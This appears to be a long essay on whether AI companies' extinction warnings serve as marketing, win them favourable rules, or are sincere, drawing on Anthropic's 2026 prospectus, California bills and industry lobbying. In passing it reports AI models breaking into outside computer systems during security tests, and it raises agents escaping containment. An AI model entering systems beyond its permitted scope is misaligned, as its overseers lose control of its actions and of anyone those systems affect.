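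This asymmetry helps the critics, because a warning of extinction doesn't lower the price an investor would pay, even one who believes it. If the warning makes AI look more powerful, it could raise *A*. The argument fails for smaller disasters, because a catastrophe that killed a million people could ruin the company and leave most of its shareholders alive to bear the loss. A warning could also lower *A* if it led governments to restrict what the company sells.

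Event studies are a standard way to measure such effects in finance. Researchers record how a company's share price moves just after an unexpected announcement, subtract the market's movement, and repeat this for many announcements. Anthropic had no listed shares in September, but prediction markets were already estimating its value, and thezvi reported a drop of about 4 percent after its third-quarter revenue came out. Someone could check the same markets for the day Coxon resigned. Without a measurement like that, the argument from rising valuations relies on timing alone.

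### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document a company uses to ask investors for money. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

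The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone proves little, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, but the content is unusual. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company acknowledged that people inside it share this concern. Anthropic also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

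The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing serve a legal purpose, though they might look like a sales pitch on the advertising theory. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The company can hardly leave that risk out of its filing, because shareholders could later sue over the omission.

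The wording of a warning is therefore better evidence than its presence. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treated most problems of control as routine, and played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He takes extinction risk very seriously, so he would probably find most prospectuses too calm. But Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying a Politico report, also reports that Anthropic attributed the existential warning to researchers and policymakers. And when Anthropic described how four of its models had entered outside computer systems, it could have told a more alarming story if it wanted to sell its shares through fear. Instead, it told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

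The founders' letter gives the critics more support. In it, the founders tell prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which links danger to power much as the theory predicts. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, said that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

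But the financial case in the prospectus doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic in effect told investors that its potential market was worth $40 trillion, its estimate of the value that the world's knowledge workers produced in 2025. Investors could also see the company's revenue, so they didn't have to infer that its product was useful from claims that it threatened humanity.

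Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. That is a reasonable complaint about the purpose of a prospectus, but it doesn't fit easily with the idea that Anthropic uses extinction warnings to impress investors.

Newsbeast reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's own public statements as a risk. According to the prospectus, what Anthropic says about safety and regulation could damage its image and lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and trouble with employees' visas. The company has therefore told investors that its warnings could cost them money, but this doesn't prove that it expects to lose by issuing them, because lawyers put almost anything that might go wrong into such a list.

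### Customers and recruits

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Most of them pay by usage. Fear of being left behind might persuade a manager to try the product, but it is a poor explanation for a growing bill unless the software is also useful. Much of the money comes from programming, where customers can check whether the code runs.

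Amodei explains the sales differently. He told Fortune, as Semafor reported, that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and he thinks the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. On this account, safety sells because it means reliability. The two explanations predict different reactions when a model escapes from a test. Customers should be impressed if they take danger as a sign of power, but worried if they are buying reliability. Anthropic warned investors of the second reaction, saying that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

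AI companies can use a reputation for safety as marketing. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" to promote itself while it neglected ordinary harms. The Associated Press also describes the company courting business customers by emphasising how careful it is. A reputation for care is worth more when buyers think the whole field is dangerous, so extinction warnings could help Anthropic without making anyone admire its power. If warnings work this way, they should help Anthropic more than rivals with a weaker reputation for safety. Researchers could test this by asking buyers about several companies before and after a warning.

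Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some support to the first inference, from warnings about AI to the belief that it is powerful. People who read extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. But the experiments did not test whether those readers also thought AI would be better at doing their accounts, or whether they would pay for it.

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that a warning makes people want the thing it warns against. In a 1996 article, *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack compared two theories about warning labels on violent television programmes. According to the forbidden-fruit theory, the labels make the programmes more attractive, while according to the tainted-fruit theory, they put viewers off. In their experiments with students, the labels increased interest in the violent programmes, which supported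 the forbidden-fruit theory.

This finding applies only partly to AI. Some viewers choose a film partly for its violence, so they also learn from the label that the film has what they want. Watching takes an evening, and they bear most of the harm themselves. Somebody curious about a chatbot that a newspaper has called dangerous may be in a similar position. A fund manager with a billion dollars to invest, or a hospital choosing software, has more to lose from a bad choice and more information to go on. Bushman and Stack also measured interest in watching, not purchases, and the danger on their labels was much milder than human extinction.

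AI companies seem to prefer reassurance in their paid advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs, eulogies and children's fan letters. He thinks this supports his broader argument that companies have to make an unpopular technology seem authentic. This choice of themes also suggests that companies don't expect ordinary customers to respond well to talk of extinction.

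The effect on recruitment is perhaps the most believable of the three. Anthropic's founders present their devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage in attracting talented people, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. An engineer who already fears AI has an obvious reason to prefer an employer who says the same. But the warning can have this effect without exaggerating anyone's idea of AI's power, so this isn't really criti-hype. Fear of AI can also make a company lose staff, as with Coxon and with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit that warns about AI.

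### Tobacco, oil and two audiences

Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger. In 1954 American tobacco companies told newspaper readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Exxon's scientists were predicting global warming by the late 1970s, yet the company later paid for advertisements that stressed the uncertainty. These companies do not seem to have thought that talk of danger was good for business.

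The comparison with tobacco companies weakens the critics' case less than it seems to. Causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette any better at what smokers buy it for, whereas the dangers of a very capable AI would come from abilities that customers want, such as planning and writing software. Makers of weapons and sports cars advertise power that can kill people. A critic could add that AI companies behave much like tobacco companies over harms that make their products look bad, such as bias and errors, and speak freely only about dangers that make them look impressive. This is the strongest version of the charge, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also publicised its own badly configured security tests, which didn't make the company look good.

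Another reply to the critics is that AI is unpopular. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. Extinction warnings are only one possible reason, along with worries about jobs, schools and data centres, so the figures can't show that the warnings backfired. But an advertising campaign would not normally count as a success if concern about the product rose while it ran.

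Critics can answer that investors and the public are different audiences. A fund that expects AI to replace expensive labour doesn't need the public to like it, and a bank that pays Anthropic to write software may not care what voters think. This is plausible, and companies do seem to tell consumers something different in their cosy television commercials.

However, each audience also hears what the other is told. Before Anthropic's prospectus was public, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported that it was expected to describe the public's hostility to AI, which would matter to investors only if it could cost them money. An investor who hears that AI might kill everyone also knows that voters and ministers have heard it. And if Anthropic mainly wanted to impress investors by frightening them, the prospectus was the place to do it,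 yet the warnings there seem to have been milder than those its staff gave everyone else.

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* also described a warning as trouble for the IPO, while the company promoted its safeguards. The British politician Darren Jones responded to the alarm by calling for an international treaty on the development of superintelligence. A treaty could limit what Anthropic is allowed to build and sell, so a warning that encourages one would be odd advertising, unless strict rules are part of what large AI companies want, as Andrew Ng has suggested.

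## Whether extinction warnings win companies the rules they want

Critics who suspect a commercial motive behind the extinction warnings disagree about which rules the companies want. Calo expects light rules, partly because the fear of losing to China would put American policymakers off regulating, while Andrew Ng expects heavy ones. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Ng told a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 that companies stoke fear to get governments to pass "anti-competitive regulation". He said a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model finds it "really annoying" when another group publishes one for free.

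Ng was talking about open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, makes a similar charge against one company, Anthropic. Ng thinks engineers can make AI agents safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, as they did with aeroplanes, but he objects to using fear of extinction to pass laws that would keep open models off the market.

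Calo, Ng and Sacks are all describing regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest firms, shape rules to their own advantage. They can do this by weakening a rule or, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1971, by asking for one, because regulation can protect established firms from newcomers.

### What each prediction would look like in law

If Calo is right, we should see AI companies oppose most binding rules, officials cite China when they reject such rules, and the surviving rules be voluntary or easy to meet. The extinction warning should also help cause these outcomes. A senator who votes against regulation because he thinks the danger is imaginary doesn't fit Calo's account, even though the companies get the same result.

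If Ng and Sacks are right, we would expect the largest companies to support expensive rules that also bind small firms and open models. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a $2 million audit each year. The audit would cost 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year and 20 percent for a startup that takes in $10 million. The large company could reasonably support the law just to drive the startup out of business.

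An exemption reverses this. If developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't need the audit, only larger companies pay for it. So the threshold is the first thing to check in any of these laws. Open models need a separate check, because some duties, such as being able to switch a model off, are easy for a company that keeps its model on its own servers but impossible for one that has let thousands of strangers copy it.

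Sincere campaigners and self-interested companies can also want the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. A safety law could therefore be a good idea with honest supporters and still increase some companies' profits.

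### Licences in Washington, amendments in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement on extinction risk, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), he said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such systems, including his own. The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators, three Democrats and a Republican, who supported the idea of a new agency, but Congress did not create one.

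Altman's proposal is the best early evidence for Ng's view. Licensing is a well-known barrier to competition, since nobody can enter the market without a licence and established companies can usually afford the lawyers to get one. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that such rules would concentrate power in the name of safety. It proposed regulating high-risk uses of AI and supporting open models instead, arguing that more people could then find and counter threats, as they do in computer security.

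But six days after the hearing, OpenAI published a narrower plan, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, Altman and two co-founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Quartz pointed out that nobody could tell which models this covered. Still, if OpenAI meant what it wrote, the rules would have exempted most small competitors.

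The same plan fits Calo's prediction fairly well. OpenAI wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and it warned against applying the standards it proposed for superintelligence to anything far less capable. The strict rules would therefore have covered systems that did not yet exist, while ChatGPT stayed under ordinary rules. This plan comes closer than any other document from these years to using a future danger as a reason for lighter rules today.

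OpenAI also lobbied the European Union while the EU was writing its AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained under freedom of information rules. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, were not "high risk" in themselves. That label would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also asked for exceptions in education and employment, for example when a teacher uses AI to draft exam questions and then checks them.

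OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave developers of large models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

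The European episode supports half of Calo's prediction. OpenAI wanted lighter rules than its public statements suggested, and Altman's short-lived threat to leave Europe is further evidence of this. But OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before the 2023 statement, and in the arguments Perrigo describes, it cited the usefulness of the systems and its own precautions and never mentioned extinction. OpenAI seems to have won these changes by ordinary lobbying.

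Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that choose to apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on the often larger companies that build the general-purpose model. Neither Calo nor Ng had predicted this. Such rules burden the largest companies less than their customers. A small firm selling software to hospitals, for example, might have to answer for a model it did not train and could not inspect.

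### The fight over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024 by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the first major attempt in the United States to turn the fear of an AI catastrophe into binding law. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*, the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who adapted such a model, but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

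The rules would have covered a startup only if it met both conditions, so if computing became cheap enough to train a very large model for $50 million, a startup that did so would still have been exempt. Companies above the thresholds would have had to publish safety plans, pay for a yearly outside audit from 2026, report incidents and be able to shut the model down.

Wiener said the thresholds would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) nonetheless lists the bill's reach to startups and open-source developers among the reasons many large technology companies opposed it or tried to weaken it. Open models were the more serious problem. By August the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, but a company that published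 a very large model would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from adapting it to cause a disaster. Meta, which gave its best models away, stood to bear much of that burden.

Most of the largest companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed this bill, which they should have liked if they wanted heavy rules. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the industry to defeat it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said the state should probably pass the bill.

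Anthropic was in between. It asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom in a letter that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the revised bill no longer created a state body to oversee AI models, and that Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement. The changes made the bill less burdensome for every company it covered and did not extend it to smaller ones, which weakens the case for calling this capture, even though a company helped write a law it would have to obey.

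OpenAI (2024) objected to Wiener's bill in a letter to him, saying that it supported the aim of safe development but wanted Congress to set the rules, since a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the country against China. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that Altman had publicly supported regulation but withdrew that support once someone proposed actual regulation. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that his bill only asked large companies to do the testing they had already promised.

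The letter also listed subjects that OpenAI thought states could properly regulate, including bias in hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI opposed the catastrophe bill but offered to help with laws on present harms. One would expect the opposite from a company that used extinction as a distraction to avoid action on those harms. But the offer carried little risk for OpenAI, because the company named no particular bill and a law on biased hiring would fall mostly on employers who use AI.

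Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve but objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost rather than by what people used them for. He wrote that it would have applied strict standards to large systems doing the most basic tasks and given the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. Ng feared that safety laws would crush small developers, but Newsom faulted this one partly for leaving them out.

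A defender of Ng could say that the large companies opposed SB 1047 because it would have put costs on them and spared their rivals, so it would not have helped them crush competition. That is a fair answer, and it means the episode can't show whether OpenAI would have supported a licence requirement that applied to everyone. But it also means that SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, was not the law that Ng says the companies want.

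### The accusation against Anthropic

Attitudes in Washington had changed by 2025. At an international AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, the government should ask whom the rules would benefit. Harrison quotes him approvingly in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect* (2025), published on an investment firm's research site. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) noted that policymakers at the summit had moved away from existential risk, which had been prominent at earlier summits.

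Altman's message had changed too. In May 2025 he appeared before Congress for the first time since asking for licences. The hearing was about beating China, and Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules. At about this time, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

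Wiener had meanwhile introduced a milder bill, SB 53. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, responded with a letter to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government (Lehane, 2025). He compared the danger of overregulation to California's environmental review law, which many people blame for delaying construction, and asked readers to imagine the space race if state rules had held back American rockets. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from them.

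Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duties that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". That was a strange request if OpenAI was trying to use regulation against startups. His first request could have helped large companies a little, since they are the most likely to already have agreements with federal agencies. But the letter mostly asks for light rules and cites China as the reason, much as Calo had predicted. Once again, there is no mention of extinction.

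Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, also apply to developers with less revenue, though few companies that size can afford such a large training run. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require a licence, outside audit or shutdown switch. Developers of open models have the same duties and may still publish their models.

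Anthropic was the first large AI company to support a California AI safety bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). The Decoder called Anthropic the only major AI company to support the bill openly, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had put legal pressure on the bill's supporters.

Two weeks after the signing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on his fear of the technology. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks responded on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for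 a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He made a point of agreeing with Vance about spreading useful applications. He defended SB 53 as a practical step while Congress did nothing, pointed to its $500 million threshold, and said he would prefer one national standard.

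Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53, because a law that exempts nearly every startup does little to hurt startups. Sacks could answer that he meant state AI bills in general, some of which have no such exemption, and that a respected company makes all of them look more reasonable by supporting one. That may be true, but to show regulatory capture he would need to name a bill that Anthropic supported and that shut out smaller rivals.

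Anthropic may have gained from a law requiring a policy on catastrophic risk. It had published one since 2023, so the law required little extra work from it and removed any advantage a less careful rival got from skipping that work. This gain would have come at the expense of other large companies, but it was probably small because OpenAI and Google had similar policies by then.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and called Amodei's approach "hubristic", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Another critic in the same article blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. That dislike had fed opposition to new data centres, which Anthropic also needs, and might be making business harder for AI companies. A company could in theory gain more from favourable rules than it loses from bad publicity, but nobody making the charge has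 tried to compare the two.

### What the companies paid for

Political spending is a more reliable sign of what companies want than testimony, and it also showed a split in the industry. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name. The committee wanted a single national framework with few burdens. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Meta set up its own committees to support industry-friendly candidates.

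In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. A single committee on the side that wanted light rules had at least five times that amount. Sacks is right that Anthropic was spending to get regulation, but the AI industry's political spending as a whole was aimed at nearly the opposite of what Ng predicted.

### National rules and a voluntary accord

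In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suited companies that wanted Congress to replace the state laws, and gave Congress little reason to hurry.

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. OpenAI had already asked for federal regulation two years earlier, in its letter opposing SB 1047, although the new request looked like a change of heart because it followed the breach of Hugging Face that July. A mandatory national law could be stricter than anything California has passed, or it could be weak and mainly serve to cancel stronger state laws. Its effect would depend largely on whether it overrides state laws and whether it has a threshold like the one in SB 53.

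On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This is close to the easy, agreeable kind of action that Calo expected in 2023, though an outside auditor could do more than a white paper if the company gives the auditor access to important information.

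The table sets out who would carry the costs of each measure.

| Measure | Who must comply | Small firms | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, May 2023 (a proposal) | Developers above an unspecified capability or computing threshold | Exempt below it | Exempt below it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Covered, with some allowances | Less paperwork below the threshold, full duties above it |
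| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or $10 million for adapting a covered model | Mostly exempt | Covered above the thresholds, with a duty of care over adapted versions |
| California SB 53, in force 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Mostly exempt | Same duties as closed models |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | No duties | No duties unless the developer signed |

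Of the five measures, only the European law places much of a burden on ordinary small developers, and the EU began writing it well before the 2023 statement, mainly to deal with present harms. The American measures that grew out of fear of catastrophe mostly leave small companies alone, and none of the five bans open models.

### Inspectors, treaties and a slower pace

The comparison with nuclear war also gave policymakers institutions to copy. OpenAI's 2023 plan proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with nuclear power stations don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. An AI version would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for safety and restrict how the developer released the system. Companies would start following the rules voluntarily, then individual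 countries would adopt them, and an international authority would come last.

An AI inspectorate would monitor chips and electricity instead of uranium. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips and a lot of power, both of which are hard to hide. But the comparison with uranium weakens once training ends, because a finished model is only a file, so inspectors would have to catch a dangerous project before or during training.

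Quartz suggested that an AI regulator could face the same obstacles as the IAEA. The agency's inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled them, left the treaty that banned it from having nuclear weapons, and then tested a bomb in 2006. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people expected in the 1960s, and inspections are probably part of the reason.

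The nuclear system also favours those who got there first, which is the feature Ng dislikes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb by 1967, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A similar regime for AI could protect companies that had already built powerful models from new competitors. Its supporters would say that keeping others out is the purpose, because each additional owner of something so dangerous raises the risk of disaster.

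That reply can't be dismissed as an excuse, and it makes the charge of capture harder to judge than Ng suggests. Suppose a law stops a company from giving away a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The law protects the public, but it also protects the company's competitors from a free product. If the model is harmless, the law only protects the competitors. Whether the law is a necessary safety rule or just a shield from competition therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, a question that the argument about motives was supposed to avoid.

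Proposals for AI companies to slow down together raise the problem more sharply, and they predate the present alarm. According to a New Yorker account quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, suggested that AI labs form a coalition and work with an international body like NATO to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley said Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. OpenAI's 2023 plan revived the idea, suggesting that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI could improve each year.

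By the autumn of 2026 people were calling this "pacing the frontier". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and according to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The first step is also by far the cheapest, because an evaluator needs only a desk and access to the models, whereas a real slowdown could cost a company a year of sales growth.

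Ng's suspicion applies more strongly to an agreed slowdown than to any of the laws. When rival companies agree to limit what they produce, competition authorities usually call it a cartel. A slowdown among the leaders would also fail if somebody else published an equally capable model for free, so it would have to bind newcomers and open models at that level. Whichever company was ahead when the agreement began might stay ahead. The strongest counterargument is that the leader gives up the most by slowing down. A government could reduce the danger of a cartel by supervising the agreement and setting the limits itself, but it would then have to resist lobbying over them.

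### The race with China

Calo expected extinction warnings about AI to affect American policymakers much as an early warning about the atomic bomb did, by starting a race. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, saying that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. The United States eventually responded by building the bomb first.

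American companies and officials certainly talk about a race. OpenAI cited China against both California bills, and Altman did so again in Congress. Anthropic, which is more willing to accept regulation, uses the theme as well. Its head of national security testified in December 2025 at a Senate hearing on China, and Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, introduced the company as a leading developer that serves government agencies. But Anthropic has used the rivalry mainly to argue for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. That is more regulation, and it costs Nvidia money. (Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the extinction warnings "cheap" and "made up" in October 2026.)

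So far, though, the politicians keenest on the race have not been the ones who fear extinction. Vance treated requests for safety rules as a trick by large companies. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as NDTV Profit reported. These men want to beat China because they think AI will bring wealth and military strength. They would presumably want this even if nobody had signed the 2023 statement.

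China's government has been more willing to publicly discuss controlling AI. It joined the declaration on AI risks at Britain's summit in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. It also wants Chinese companies to lead, and they publish many of the best open models. An American law against open models would therefore burden American developers and leave Chinese ones free to keep publishing theirs, at least outside the United States.

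The two governments have found some common ground. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing's statement called by the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. The channel may matter more than the difference in names, because it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack. But neither government appears to have accepted inspectors in data centres, which would be a much bigger step than a dialogue.

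### Which prediction the record fits

Calo's prediction matches what most AI companies have lobbied for better than Ng's does. OpenAI worked to reduce its duties in Europe, opposed SB 1047, and asked California for an easier way to comply with the state's laws. Google and Meta also preferred lighter rules, and the largest political committee spent its money to promote such rules. The United States now has modest duties in states such as California and New York, and a national promise that no court can enforce.

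The record does not support Calo's explanation. The arguments that won were about innovation, jobs, China and the confusion of fifty different state laws. Those who raised extinction or catastrophe in the debate, such as Wiener and Anthropic, mostly wanted more regulation. The main exception is OpenAI, which used superintelligence in its 2023 plan to argue for leaving existing models alone. It is hard to find a legislator who voted for fewer rules because they accepted the danger of extinction.

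Ng's prediction fits Altman's 2023 request for licences and might yet fit an agreement to slow down, but it doesn't fit the laws. Both California bills exempted most small companies, and most large companies opposed the stricter one. Ng may be right that some executives would like to suppress free models, but so far they have not persuaded an American legislature to do it.

A warning about catastrophe helped to produce SB 53, a binding law, which Calo did not expect, and the law puts its costs on the largest companies, which Ng did not expect. The companies also disagreed with one another, so any theory about what "the industry" wants from its warnings has to explain why Anthropic put money behind safeguards while OpenAI's president funded a committee that fought them. A national law would be a fairer test of Ng's theory than any existing law. If OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one that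 required a licence to publish an open model and had no exemption for small developers, Ng would have good reason to say that he had predicted it.

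## Whether the warnings are sincere and what self-interest proves

In October 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that three of the critics' theories were "clearly false". The theories were that the warnings advertise AI, distract people from nearer harms or win favourable rules. He argued that experts outside the companies worry just as much as those inside, and that the companies' leaders voiced the fear before they had companies. Both reasons concern whether the speakers mean what they say. He also thought that such a corporate plot would be stupid, but that depends on whether the warnings benefit the companies.

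Calo had already conceded that most signers were sincere, so Alexander's evidence is most relevant to critics such as Ng, who calls the warnings a business tactic.

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander begins with the AI Impacts survey, in which about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Most of the researchers surveyed were academics, so the fear is common among people with no AI company to promote. But the figures he cites don't compare academics with company staff, so they can't show that the two groups are equally worried.

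He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only since 2023, when he left Google after about ten years there. Google had bought his start-up. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which no longer existed by the time he became known for his warnings. Both men knew the industry well, but neither had an AI model to sell when he gave his warnings.

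Hinton left Google at 75, so he probably gave up little by resigning. The warning has been hard on him in another way, since he told the New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work. Ball reports that when the BBC asked him in September 2026 about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, Hinton called it "not unreasonable". Hinton may find it flattering to have invented something that might end the world, but the same suspicion would apply to any scientist who warned about his own field.

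Alexander lists Paul Christiano among those who left a company and then warned, because he quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about half. But by the autumn of 2026, Christiano sat on OpenAI's board. People move between companies, universities and nonprofits so often that someone who is independent one year may not be the next.

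### What the company leaders said before

Alexander claims that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. The original documents support him well on Sam Altman, fairly well on Elon Musk and only partly on Dario Amodei.

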